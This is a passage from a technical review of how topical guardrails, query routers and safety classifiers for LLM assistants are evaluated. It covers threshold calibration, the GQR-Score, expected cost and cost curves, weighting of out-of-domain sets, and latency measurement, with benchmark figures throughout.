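The rule's guarantee covers only new queries that resemble the calibration queries. If real users write differently from the people on a legal forum, the false-rejection rate can be far from 5%. For Fomin's activation classifier, the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets left out of training. Using 0.5 everywhere lowered F1 by 17 points on one dataset and by less than one point on two others.

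Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the usual default of 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* tests safety classifiers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Two models fine-tuned for safety, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, had their highest F1 at a threshold around 0.1. The results of Gemma 3 27B, which the researchers only prompted, barely changed with the threshold. This would happen if nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1, and the researchers also found overconfident scores on texts that human annotators considered ambiguous. Because the 0.1 threshold comes from the test results, it shows that 0.5 was a poor choice for the two fine-tuned models on this benchmark, but not that 0.1 is a good default elsewhere.

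A threshold that is sensible on familiar data may do nothing on a new subject. *SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) describes a router that chooses between language models instead of subject domains. The router first answers 16 questions about the query, such as how much reasoning it needs, and the spread of probability over the possible answers measures the router's uncertainty. On familiar data, this measure ranked the router's mistakes slightly better than the margin between its top choices did.

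The researchers then withheld one of five subject areas from training, set an uncertainty cut-off on the other four, and applied it to the fifth. The router kept 96.8% of queries and reached an accuracy of 65.38%, compared with 65.32% when it kept them all. This implies that roughly 63% of the rejected queries would have been answered correctly, so the cut-off removed almost as many good decisions as rejecting the same number of queries at random would have. Rejecting uncertain choices differs from rejecting OOD queries, but a guardrail's threshold has the same problem when OOD queries don't produce unusual scores.

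### Thresholds that depend on the number of routes

Adding a domain can also make an existing threshold too low. An embedding router accepts a query if its best match scores above the threshold, and every new domain gives an off-topic query another chance of a high score. Similarly, the highest of several random numbers tends to rise as more are drawn. For a standard normal distribution, the highest of three draws averages 0.85 and the highest of 14 averages 1.70, while the median stays around 0.

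Srun, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured this effect. They represented each domain by a description of 40 to 60 words, written by an LLM, and tested 14 models that score how well a query fits a description. The router's confidence is the gap between the highest score and the median score over all K domains. It accepts the query if the gap exceeds a threshold that grows with K:

T(K) = c₀ + c₁ ln K

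To fit the constants c₀ and c₁ for each model, Srun and colleagues used 100 off-topic queries from the CLINC150 validation set and 14 subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. For each pool size from three to eight, they took every combination of subjects (364 for three) and found the gap that 90% of the off-topic queries stayed below. They averaged these gaps for each size and fitted the curve to the six averages. Unlike the rule above, this method fixes the false-acceptance rate and needs no ID queries. When they compared percentiles using some ID queries, 95% gave a slightly better balance than 90% but rejected more supported queries.

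The test had 100 exam questions per subject and 300 off-topic queries, half from CLINC150 and half from BANKING77. The table compares the adaptive threshold with a fixed threshold that was set for three subjects and reused for 14. The 14-subject case was not used in the fit.

| Model (14 subjects) | Fixed: ID accuracy | Fixed: OOD rejection | Adaptive: ID accuracy | Adaptive: OOD rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
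| bge-large (bi-encoder) | 73.36 | 32.00 | 68.36 | 72.00 |
| Reason-ModernColBERT | 71.57 | 66.00 | 67.79 | 93.67 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-4B (cross-encoder) | 82.64 | 46.33 | 81.50 | 80.67 |

The fixed threshold admitted 34 to 68% of off-topic queries. With three subjects, it had admitted 3 to 11%. The adaptive threshold raised the rejection rate for off-topic queries by 28 to 40 points and lowered in-domain accuracy by 1 to 5. Overall accuracy reflects little of this improvement. For bge-large it rose by only 3 points, because 1,400 of the 1,700 test queries were in domain.

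The choice of queries made the test fairly easy, because exam questions look nothing like requests to a bank or a phone assistant, and half of the off-topic test queries came from the same collection as the calibration queries. Even so, bge-large's rejection rate fell from 89.33% to 73.33%, far below the intended 90%, when the pool grew from 10 subjects to 12. That step added marketing and sociology, and marketing may have attracted some of the banking queries. If so, a formula that counts domains can't fully correct for the effect, because it depends on which domains an owner adds.

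Srun and colleagues also reused the constants, without refitting, on nine medical specialties, with exam questions from four other subjects as the off-topic queries. The six models shown rejected between 74.33% and 99.33% of the off-topic queries, so a threshold designed to admit 10% of them admitted from under 1% to about 26%. Refitting on the medical data changed most results by only a few points, but it raised bge-large's ID accuracy by about 12 points because the old threshold had been too strict.

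They also warn that with more domains, the gaps for supported and off-topic queries move closer together, and no threshold can separate scores that overlap. They suggest routing in two stages, first to a group of domains and then to one domain within it, but have not yet tested this.

GQR-Bench always has three domains, so none of this affects its rankings. But an owner who adds employment advice and tax to a law, finance and health assistant should recheck the threshold after each addition, whatever the formula.

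### Guardrails that expose no score

Many commercial guardrails return only a verdict, so Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, compared 19 safety guardrails by recall, false-positive rate and F1 at their given settings, rather than by measures that require a sweep. They add that there is no clear evidence that an LLM's label probabilities are calibrated (if they were, 80% of texts scoring 0.8 would be unsafe). This is a good reason not to read a score as a probability, but sweeps can still be used because they depend only on whether unsafe texts tend to score higher than safe ones.

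You can't tell a weak guardrail from a lenient one by its verdicts alone. Azure Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, flagged none of the unsafe finance texts in POLY-GUARD, but this doesn't show whether a stricter setting would have caught them. Some services return a coarse level, such as low, medium or high. Tasawong and colleagues converted these levels to numbers and swept a threshold over them. Three levels give only a few points on the curve, but that is still more informative than the single point you get from verdicts.

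When one guardrail returns only a verdict and no score, the experimenter can still adjust the other guardrail's threshold. Fomin measured how often a finished product flagged harmless prompts, then set the activation classifier's threshold to flag the same share. The results for PromptGuard 2, Meta's small detector of malicious prompts, show why matching these rates matters.

| | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Harmless prompts flagged |
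|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 0.4 |
| Activation classifier, threshold 0.5 | 69.7 | 71.2 | 66.7 | 6.8 |
| Activation classifier, matched threshold | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 0.4 |

At its default threshold, the activation classifier appears far ahead of PromptGuard 2 on all three kinds of attack, but it also flags 17 times as many harmless prompts. When their false-alarm rates match, PromptGuard 2 detects more than twice as many jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and nearly twice as many indirect injections.

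Routers should be compared at equal ID accuracy, because it counts misrouted queries as errors. An experimenter could sweep WideMLP's threshold until its ID accuracy equals the gatekeeper's and then compare OOD rejection rates, or match the rejection rates and compare ID accuracy. If WideMLP can't reach the gatekeeper's ID accuracy at any threshold, that is also worth reporting.

If neither guardrail has a score, the experimenter can try to create one. With an LLM that allows random sampling, asking the same question ten times and counting how often it answers "Other" gives a score with 11 possible values, but takes ten times as many calls. Prompts of increasing strictness also give several points, although each prompt may change how well the model separates the groups as well as how strict it is.

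Otherwise the comparison is conclusive only if one guardrail is at least as good on both rates and better on one. In the medical test by Srun and colleagues, with nine specialties, Qwen2.5 32B rejected every off-topic query but sent only 57.22% of medical questions to the right specialty. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 63.33% of off-topic queries and sent 67.41% of medical questions to the right specialty. Each model is better on one rate, so we can't tell from these figures whether Llama is worse at separating medical from off-topic queries or just accepts queries more readily.

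## Weighing domain accuracy against rejection

At each setting, a guardrail has an ID accuracy and an OOD rejection rate. To rank guardrails, an experimenter has to combine these rates into one number, and the ranking depends heavily on the formula used. Of the six guardrails from the 2025 tests compared above, multilingual BERT comes last under one reasonable formula and second under another.

### The GQR-Score and what it assumes

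Šléher and colleagues use the harmonic mean:

GQR-Score = 2 · ID · OOD / (ID + OOD)

Here ID is the in-domain accuracy and OOD is the out-of-domain rejection rate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula gives 2 × 95.66 × 88.00 / 183.66 = 91.67.

The harmonic mean gives a low score to guardrails that do only half of the job. A router that rejects every query has an OOD rejection rate of 100% and an ID accuracy of 0%. The ordinary average is 50, but the harmonic mean is 0, and a router that never rejects anything also scores 0. In their follow-up, Šléher and colleagues explain that a guarded router "should not win by refusing everything". Llama 3.2 3B rejected nearly everything in the 2025 tests and scored 41.72, where an ordinary average would have given it 63.1. OffTopicEval combines its acceptance and refusal rates in the same way. The score also doesn't depend on how many ID and OOD queries the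 test contains, since each rate is calculated within its own group.

The problem is how much weight each rate receives. Hand and Christen (2018), in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, studied record linkage, the task of deciding whether two database entries describe the same person or thing. They showed that the harmonic mean of precision and recall equals a weighted arithmetic mean whose weights differ from one method to the next. They argue that the weights should come from the problem and the user, because otherwise each method is judged by a different criterion.

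The GQR-Score is likewise a weighted average, in which ID accuracy has the weight OOD / (ID + OOD). The lower of a guardrail's two rates therefore always counts for more. The weight on ID accuracy is 48% for Llama 3.1 8B, 17% for BERT and 79% for Llama 3.2 3B.

As a result, rejecting queries at random can raise the GQR-Score. Suppose a filter in front of BERT rejects 40% of all queries at random. ID accuracy falls from 99.90% to 59.94%, and the OOD rejection rate rises from 19.80% to 51.88%. The GQR-Score rises from 33.05 to 55.62, whereas an ordinary average would fall from 59.9 to 55.9.

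Using the GQR-Score also implies assumptions about how much traffic is out of domain and how bad each kind of error is. Starting from Llama's two rates, an extra point of OOD rejection raises the score about 1.18 times as much as an extra point of ID accuracy. That weighting is right for an owner if 54% of the traffic is out of domain and both kinds of error are equally bad. It is also right if 5% of the traffic is out of domain and admitting an OOD query is about 22 times as bad as failing a legitimate one. Some owners may be in one of these positions, but a help desk with mostly on-topic users and a harmless main system is far from both.

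### Expected error

An owner who can estimate the traffic and the costs doesn't need a default. Let p be the OOD share, a the cost of an error on an ID query and b the cost of admitting an OOD query. With the rates written as fractions, the average cost per query is

expected error = (1 − p) · a · (1 − ID) + p · b · (1 − OOD)

Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, calls the general form of this the expected cost, and says that it appears in every statistical learning textbook but machine-learning papers rarely use it. The formula also works when the test set doesn't have a realistic mix of in-domain and out-of-domain queries. About 60% of the queries in GQR-Bench are out of domain, but an owner can combine the benchmark's two error rates with the out-of-domain share expected after launch.

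Suppose p is 5% and both kinds of error have a weight of 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, the expected error is 0.95 × 4.34% + 0.05 × 12.00%, or 4.7%. The last column of the table keeps p at 5% but gives admitting an OOD query ten times the weight of failing an ID query.

| Guardrail | GQR-Score | Cost per 100 queries, equal costs | Cost per 100 queries, b = 10a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.67 | 4.7 | 10.1 |
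| WideMLP, threshold 0.99 | 87.74 | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.90 | 85.33 | 9.6 | 18.4 |
| bge-small + SVM | 82.94 | 2.0 | 15.0 |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.75 | 82.26 | 7.3 | 19.3 |
| fastText | 80.12 | 5.5 | 19.6 |
| MiniLM + Semantic Router | 57.69 | 12.4 | 38.3 |
| Multilingual BERT | 33.05 | 4.1 | 40.2 |
| Send everything to the health model | 0 | 67.7 | 112.7 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |

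If every error counts equally, the six guardrails rank very differently than under the GQR-Score. The SVM moves to the top, BERT goes from last to second, and WideMLP at 0.99 goes from second to last. The ranking changes because the GQR-Score gives rejection about half of the weight, although it concerns only one query in twenty. The harmonic mean isn't the cause, since an ordinary average of the two rates puts the six in the same order as the GQR-Score.

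Ranking by expected error also reorders the newer models. Gemma 3 27B had the best GQR-Score in the 2026 follow-up but has an expected error of 5.2%, while Phi-4 14B, ninth among the models with the fixed prompt, has 4.2%. The SVM beats every LLM in both studies because no LLM routes more than about 96% of ID queries correctly.

This helps the case for small classifiers, though not for WideMLP, which Šléher and colleagues put forward. It also depends heavily on the SVM's ID accuracy of 99.42%, measured on queries from the same three sources as its training data. When the OOD share is low, expected error depends mostly on ID accuracy, the figure that shortcuts are most likely to inflate. If the SVM's ID accuracy dropped below about 96.5% on queries from real users while Llama's stayed the same, Llama would have the lower expected error.

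Llama gets 3.76 more ID queries in a hundred wrong than the SVM, and the SVM admits 16.85 more OOD queries in a hundred than Llama. If both kinds of error are equally bad, Llama overtakes the SVM when the OOD share p exceeds 18%, the solution to 3.76(1 − p) = 16.85p. The OOD share in real assistants may well be above or below this. In JPMorgan's labelled sample of real queries, 23% were off-topic, although the sample may not have the same mix as the traffic.

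When admitting an OOD query is weighted ten times as heavily, the balance point falls to 2.2%, so Llama is clearly ahead at p = 5%. BERT drops back to last place. The best of WideMLP's three published thresholds also rises from 0.75 to 0.90.

How much harm each error does depends on what happens after the guardrail's decision. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection, point out that a user can sometimes get past a chatbot's own refusal by rephrasing, but a query blocked by a gateway never reaches the model. This makes a wrongly blocked query more harmful, which raises a. The main system may decline an off-topic question that slips through, which lowers b. For a health assistant, b is much higher for the question about the dog and the grapes than for the one about Bolivia's neighbours.

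### When nobody knows the OOD share

Defenders of a balanced score can reply that these calculations need numbers nobody has. Before launch there is no traffic, so p is a guess, and it may change as users learn what the assistant can do. Deciding how much each kind of error matters is hardly easier. Hand and Christen report that doctors find it very difficult to weigh a missed disease against a false diagnosis, and that the problem remains hard even in finance, where everything has a price. The maintainers of a public benchmark can't choose p for all their readers, so treating the two rates alike is a sensible default.

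That is a fair defence of sorting a leaderboard by a balanced score. But uncertainty about p is also a reason to show the results for every p, which turns out to be simple. Ferrer shows that with two classes the traffic shares and the costs reduce to a single number. For a guardrail, it can take the form of an effective OOD share:

q = p·b / (p·b + (1 − p)·a)

With equal costs, q is just p. With p = 5% and b = 10a, q is 34.5%, so the guardrails rank exactly as they would at equal costs if 34.5% of the traffic were out of domain. After dividing by the total p·b + (1 − p)·a, the expected error becomes

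(1 − q)(1 − ID) + q(1 − OOD)

On a plot with q on the horizontal axis, each guardrail is a straight line from its ID error rate on the left to its false-acceptance rate on the right. Drummond and Holte devised such plots, called cost curves, to compare classifiers when both the class ratio and the misclassification costs are unknown. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, gives an example with Japanese credit-screening data, where the lines for a full decision tree and a tree with a single question cross at about 0.45. The full tree performs better below that point and the single-question tree above it, which an average over the whole range would not show.

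The table gives points on the lines for four guardrails from the 2025 tests. It also includes two reference lines, one for an ideal router that sends every ID query to the right domain but never rejects a query, and one for a guardrail that rejects everything.

| Effective OOD share q | Multilingual BERT | bge-small + SVM | Llama 3.1 8B | WideMLP, 0.99 | Perfect routing, no rejection | Reject everything |
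|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 15.4 | 1.0 | 99.0 |
| 5% | 4.1 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 15.2 | 5.0 | 95.0 |
| 20% | 16.1 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 20.0 | 80.0 |
| 50% | 40.2 | 14.7 | 8.2 | 12.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 80% | 64.2 | 23.2 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 80.0 | 20.0 |

Among the six guardrails, BERT is the best choice when q is below 0.9%, the SVM between 0.9% and 18%, Llama between 18% and 77%, and WideMLP between 77% and 91%. Above 91%, an owner would do better to reject everything. fastText and the embedding router are never the best choice, because the SVM beats both on both rates. An owner who knows only that q is between 2% and 15% can therefore choose the SVM, at least on this benchmark.

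A guardrail with an adjustable threshold has one line for each setting. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), a comparison of methods for judging medical predictions, describes the lower edge of such a family of lines, which corresponds to the best points on the ROC curve. Of the three published WideMLP settings, 0.75 is best when q is below 28%, 0.90 between 28% and 37%, and 0.99 above 37%. The 0.99 setting, which gives WideMLP its place in the GQR-Bench ranking, therefore suits only an owner with a large OOD share or a strong aversion to false acceptances. A plot should compare the lower edges that a full threshold sweep would produce for each guardrail.

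### Averaging over the OOD sets

Holte concedes that cost curves don't deal with changes inside a class. This matters for guardrails because the OOD rejection rate averages over very different kinds of query, and their mix can change while p stays the same. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector that raised false alarms on 11.8% of ordinary harmless agent runs but on 38.7% of harmless runs chosen to be difficult. Its false-alarm rate in use would therefore depend on the share of harmless runs that were difficult, and the paper concludes that this mix affects precision as much as the rarity of attacks does.

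GQR-Bench weights each of its seven OOD sets equally, regardless of size. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) places measures on a spectrum from "micro", which weights every item equally, to "macro", which weights every class equally. The benchmark's average over its sets belongs at the macro end. The table compares this average with two alternatives, calculated from the published rates for each set.

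| Guardrail | Each set counts equally | Each query counts equally | Each query counts equally, benign sets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.00 | 95.2 | 87.9 |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.99 | 91.25 | 92.3 | 98.8 |
| bge-small + SVM | 71.15 | 67.4 | 61.9 |
| fastText | 68.85 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| MiniLM + Semantic Router | 42.45 | 41.2 | 93.9 |
| Multilingual BERT | 19.80 | 22.0 | 6.9 |

WideMLP rejects more queries than Llama when the seven sets count equally, but fewer when every query counts equally. Weighting by query raises Llama's GQR-Score to 95.4 and WideMLP's to only 88.2, so Llama's lead grows from 3.9 points to 7.2. The cause is the machine-learning set, where Llama rejects 46% of queries and WideMLP 94%. That difference adds 6.8 points to WideMLP's rejection rate relative to Llama's when the seven sets are averaged, but less than half a point when every query counts equally,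 because the set contains under 1% of the queries.

Neither average has much claim to be the right one. Weighting by size gives HateXplain 44% of the total only because its makers collected many posts. The last column, which leaves out the five abuse collections, gives yet another order. The best answer for an owner is to estimate the mix and weight the sets accordingly:

OOD rejection rate = m₁R₁ + m₂R₂ + … + m₇R₇

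Here Rⱼ is the rate on set j, and mⱼ is the share of OOD traffic that resembles that set. Šléher and colleagues report all seven rates for each guardrail, which makes this calculation possible, and other benchmarks should do the same.

The choice of weighting matters less when OOD queries are rare. At p = 5%, with both kinds of error counted equally, switching from weighting sets equally to weighting queries equally moves Llama's expected error from 4.7% to 4.4% and the SVM's from 2.0% to 2.2%. But the OOD share above which Llama has the lower expected error falls from 18% to 12%, enough to change which model some owners would choose.

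Readers also need to know which average a table contains. In the 2026 follow-up, the averages labelled as size-weighted are actually unweighted. With DSPy's own prompt, Granite 4 Tiny has an OOD rejection rate of 76.45% in the table, but 84.7% when weighted by size. The finding that GEPA was not the best strategy for any model depends on which average is used. With size weights, Granite 4 Tiny has a GQR-Score of 87.73 with GEPA and 87.71 with DSPy's own prompt, which is nearly a tie.

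The benchmark's project page has a different error. For the three versions of NeMo Guardrails, the column for the average over all seven sets repeats the average over the five abuse sets, which leaves out the two benign ones. The version with Llama 3.2 3B is therefore listed at 58.64%. Its average over all seven is 42.12%, because it rejected 1.67% of the queries in one benign set and none in the other.

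Pooling has the same effect elsewhere. In *From Detection to Decision*, an eBay study of prompt-injection detectors, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) combined four collections into 47,611 test inputs. One collection, BIPIA, supplied 76% of them. The researchers warn that the pooled results describe this mixture and are not a general ranking, and they also report results for each dataset.

### Rejected or misrouted

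ID accuracy also merges false rejections with misrouting, and the published GQR-Bench results don't separate the two. Write f for the false-rejection rate and m for the misrouting rate, so that 1 − ID = f + m. The expected error then has three terms:

(1 − p)(a₁·f + a₂·m) + p·b·(1 − OOD)

The penalties a₁ and a₂ can differ greatly. If the guardrail blocks the tenant's deposit question, she knows she has no answer and can look elsewhere. If it sends the question to the finance model, she may get a confident reply about savings accounts, or a good answer if the model knows some tenancy law. The owner has to decide which error is worse, because that depends on the specialist models.

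False rejections and misrouting also need different remedies. Lowering the threshold reduces false rejections but can't correct the choice of domain. It may increase misrouting, because some of the newly admitted queries go to the wrong domain. An owner who sees only that ID accuracy is 84% can't tell whether to move the threshold or collect better training data.

For WideMLP, results at the published thresholds partly separate rejected in-domain queries from misrouted ones. Raising the threshold doesn't change which domain has the highest output, so any query routed correctly at 0.75 but not at 0.99 must have been rejected. In-domain accuracy fell by 9.2 points between these settings. At 0.99, WideMLP therefore rejects at least 9.2% of legitimate queries and at most 15.5%, its total in-domain error.

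This range says something about the people who get a refusal. The share of blocked queries that really are out of domain is

p·OOD / (p·OOD + (1 − p)·f)

At p = 5%, between 66% and 76% of the queries that WideMLP blocks at 0.99 would be legitimate, even though it rejects 91% of OOD queries. The legitimate share would be at most 13% for the SVM and at most 48% for Llama.

Security researchers know this as the base-rate problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. If a detector catches all 20 and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are genuine, and Axelsson expected that the person on duty would soon ignore every alarm.

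Recent detectors also lose precision when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one with an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data. Its precision was 89.3% with nine harmless inputs per attack, but would be 7.0% with 999. The detector of hijacked agents described above had an AUROC of 0.879, but would raise about 12 false alarms for each true one if attacks occurred in 2% of runs.

Off-topic queries are much more common than intrusions, so a topical guardrail is in a better position than an intrusion detector. The two also differ in whom a false alarm affects. A false intrusion alarm wastes an analyst's time, whereas a topical guardrail usually acts without human review, so its mistakes affect the user directly. Šléher and colleagues acknowledge in their follow-up that over-rejection denies people legal, financial or medical help and most affects queries that share words with sensitive content.

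Publishing the full table of counts would settle most of these questions. With three domains, the table has a row for each true domain and each OOD set, and columns for law, finance, health and rejection. Readers can use it to calculate false rejections and misrouting for each domain, and to see which specialist receives the OOD queries that aren't rejected. Ferrer's expected cost can be computed directly from such a table, with a separate cost for each cell. This makes it possible to assign a higher cost to a dog owner's question that reaches the health model than to one that reaches the finance model.

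### Guardrails that ignore the query

A cost of 4.7 per 100 queries is hard to interpret without a baseline. Ferrer divides the expected cost by that of the best system that always gives the same answer. If the ratio is above 1, the owner should discard the system and use the constant answer.

One of Ferrer's examples shows how a balanced measure can make a poor classifier look useful. A test has 900 items of a common class and 100 of a rare one, and a classifier finds all the rare items but wrongly flags 450 of the common ones. Its average error over the two classes is 25%, half that of a system that always gives the same answer. But it makes 450 errors in total, while a system that never flagged anything would make only 100, so the classifier is worse if all errors are equally bad.

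In the eBay study, Lan and colleagues let a detector handle the clear inputs and passed the uncertain ones to an LLM reviewer. For illustration, they set a cost of 1 for blocking a harmless input, 100 for missing an attack and 0.5 for each review. The settings that first brought missed attacks below 1% cost between 1.35 and 1.39 per input. But only 11.8% of the inputs were harmless, so blocking everything would have cost 0.118 per input, less than a tenth as much. Their cost table omits this baseline. These cost figures therefore can't support a choice between the detectors. The comparison doesn't prove the detectors worthless, since attacks made up 88% of this mixture and Lan and colleagues say its costs do not carry over to deployment.

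A plot can include lines for systems that always give the same answer. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) draws these lines as a "tent" that rises from zero on the left to a peak and falls back to zero on the right. A two-class system is useful only where its line is below the tent.

With several domains, a baseline that accepts every query must also choose a domain for each one. Sending them all to health, the largest domain in the test, gives an ID accuracy of 34% and an expected error of 67.7% at p = 5% with all errors weighted equally. All six guardrails easily beat that. A router with its rejection switched off is a harder and more useful baseline. BERT without a threshold would still route at least 99.90% of ID queries correctly, so its expected error would be at most 5.1%. Llama's 4.7% is only slightly better, and fastText's 5.5% is worse.

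If 5% of traffic is OOD and all errors are weighted equally, WideMLP does worse with a threshold of 0.99 than with none. Its expected error at 0.99 is 15.2%. Without a threshold, the expected error would be at most 11.0%, because ID accuracy would be at least the 93.67% reached at 0.75. Fence's off-topic guardrail was also slightly less accurate than the accept-everything baseline.

Always accepting and always rejecting both get a GQR-Score of 0, but a guardrail that can't tell ID from OOD queries can still score 50. It does so if it rejects half of all queries at random and sends every accepted ID query to the right domain, which gives it 50% on both rates. Because several classifiers on this benchmark route almost perfectly, 50 is a fairer reference point than 0, and BERT's 33.05 is well below it.

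## Measuring efficiency alongside accuracy

Expected error penalizes wrong decisions but doesn't account for the resources needed to run the guardrail, and the main argument for small classifiers is that they need fewer resources. "Efficient" can refer to at least eight quantities, and a guardrail can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | What it is | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Single-request latency | time from one query to its decision, with no other traffic | a user is waiting |
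| Tail latency | the time that, say, 99% of requests stay below (P99) | the owner promises a response time |
| Throughput | queries per second that the guardrail can sustain | traffic is heavy |
| Memory | space the running model occupies | choosing hardware |
| Disk size | space the stored files occupy | small devices, frequent downloads |
| Energy | watt-hours per query | large volumes, battery power |
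| Price | money per thousand queries | budgeting |
| One-off costs | labelling, training, changing a domain | new or changing assistants |

### Latency in GQR-Bench

In 2025, Šléher and colleagues measured latency on a computer with two RTX 4090 graphics cards. They sent queries one at a time and in batches of up to 256, and divided each batch's time by the number of queries in it.

| Guardrail | GQR-Score | ms per query, batch of 1 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 256 | Disk size |
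|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 80.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 221 MB |
| bge-small + SVM | 82.94 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 88 MB |
| Multilingual BERT | 33.05 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2 GB |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.99 | 87.74 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 592 MB |
| bge-small + XGBoost | 81.04 | 21.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 79 MB |
| MiniLM + Semantic Router | 57.69 | 35.5 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 121 MB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.67 | 63 | 20 | 23 | 4.9 GB |
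| GPT-4o-mini | 91.61 | 667 | 78 | 39 | none (hosted) |

For single queries, fastText is about 700 times faster than Llama, and WideMLP is about 17 times faster. The paper describes WideMLP's advantage over Llama as "two orders of magnitude", or about 100 times, but that description fits GPT-4o-mini better, since it takes 186 times as long as WideMLP. WideMLP never took less than 2.4 ms, although the paper reports sub-millisecond latencies for both it and fastText. In batches of 256, WideMLP is only nine times faster than Llama.

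WideMLP isn't especially fast among the classifiers either. BERT, a far larger network, is just as fast, and the SVM takes less than half as long and needs about a seventh of the disk space.

Some of these figures reflect the software more than the method. The embedding router takes 35.5 ms with MiniLM embeddings, while an SVM on the same embeddings takes 2.0 ms. Both times include embedding the query, so that step takes at most 2 ms, and comparing one vector with a few others takes very little computation. The other 33 ms almost certainly come from the library or the test code. XGBoost has a similar overhead. It takes about 22 ms for a single query, whichever features it uses, but under 1 ms in batches.

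Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, warn against confusing the performance of an implementation with that of its algorithm. They cite NanoFlow, a system for running language models that raised throughput 1.91-fold. Its developers found that most of the gain came from general engineering and that their central idea contributed only 16% when tested alone. By the same reasoning, 35.5 ms is a fair figure for that version of Semantic Router on that computer, but not for embedding routers in general.

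Disk size depends on what the files contain, even though it looks safer and Šléher and colleagues call it a robust measure across technical setups. Multilingual BERT has about 178 million weights, which take up 0.7 GB at 32 bits each. Its listed size of 2 GB is about three times that, which would make sense if the files also held the two extra numbers per weight that a common training algorithm keeps. ModernBERT's listed 1.7 GB fits the same pattern. If the files do hold these extra numbers, an owner could delete about two thirds of each model's data before deployment.

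### Conditions to fix or state

GPT-4o-mini's 667 ms latency includes the trip to the provider's servers and any queue there, whereas Llama ran on the testers' own computer. The figure is useful to an owner who plans to call such a service, but it is a poor measure of the model's own speed. It also depends on the caller's location and the time of day, so a report should state both.

Dividing a batch's processing time by its size measures throughput, not how long each user waits. At 22.6 ms per query, Llama takes 5.8 seconds to process a batch of 256, and every user waits that long if the answers come back together. GPT-4o-mini's drop from 667 to 39 ms probably means only that the test ran many requests at the same time.

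Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, reduces memory use and often running time, but sometimes slightly reduces accuracy. Llama's 8 billion weights would fill 16 GB at 16 bits each, so the 4.9 GB file uses about 5 bits per weight. A benchmark needs to measure accuracy and latency on the same quantised version. In the 2026 follow-up, Šléher and colleagues used each model's default quantisation. They say they ran the models with vLLM, but the reference they give is for Ollama, a different program, which makes the latencies harder to reproduce.

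The follow-up measured a warm start, with the model already in memory and handling one request at a time. In a cold start, the first user also waits for the model to load, which matters to an owner who shuts down idle models to save money.

Measuring one request at a time also leaves out queues. Suppose queries arrive at random and a guardrail handles them singly, taking s milliseconds each and staying busy for a fraction ρ of the time. Standard queueing theory gives

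average wait before processing = ρs / (2(1 − ρ))

At 10 queries per second, Llama is busy 63% of the time, and its average latency rises from 63 to about 116 ms. At 15 per second, it is busy 94% of the time, and its latency averages about 565 ms. WideMLP stays below 4 ms at both rates, so Llama's latency grows from 17 times WideMLP's to about 150 times. Real servers process several queries at once, so the slowdown starts at a higher query rate, but it still happens.

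*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a paper on running language models, recommends that load tests use realistic text lengths, wait until the server reaches a steady state, report tail percentiles, and send requests on a schedule that doesn't depend on the replies. A test program that waits for each reply before sending the next query slows down when the server does, so an overloaded server appears healthy.

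The test program can also cause the opposite error. In *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks*, Chandrasekar and Kramberger (2026) found that widely used benchmarking tools run as a single Python process. At high request rates, replies queue inside the tool, and the tool counts the wait as model latency. Spreading the test over several processes fixes this.

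For latency, GQR-Bench reports only averages. Agrawal and colleagues recommend reporting at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, because one system can be faster than another at the 99th percentile but slower at the 90th. The slowest 1% of responses can also affect far more than 1% of users. If slow responses are independent, a user who sends 20 messages has an 18% chance of getting at least one of them.

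### Longer prompts in the follow-up

The seven models that Šléher and colleagues chose for prompt optimisation took between 0.02 and 0.05 seconds per query with the standard prompt and between 0.05 and 0.28 seconds with the optimised prompts, roughly two to six times as long. The optimised prompts raised the GQR-Score of some of these models but also slowed their response to every query.

Šléher and colleagues attribute the slowdown to longer prompts. But DSPy's own prompt, which contains no examples, slowed most models about as much as the few-shot prompt. The reply format may be part of the reason. A language model reads its prompt in parallel but writes one token at a time, so a few extra words around the label can add more time than several examples in the prompt. Reporting the number of input and output tokens would settle the question.

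fastText is two to three orders of magnitude faster than the language models. The follow-up repeats the claim that WideMLP is too, but at 3.6 ms it is only 6 to 14 times faster than the language models with standard prompts, and at most 78 times faster than those with optimised prompts.

Šléher and colleagues also write that Qwen3.5 9B with few-shot prompting comes within 0.3 points of Gemma 3 27B at lower latency. However, the plot they cite appears to show latencies with the standard prompt. If so, they are combining a few-shot score with a standard-prompt latency, and the speed advantage with few-shot prompting may be smaller or absent.

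### The Pareto frontier

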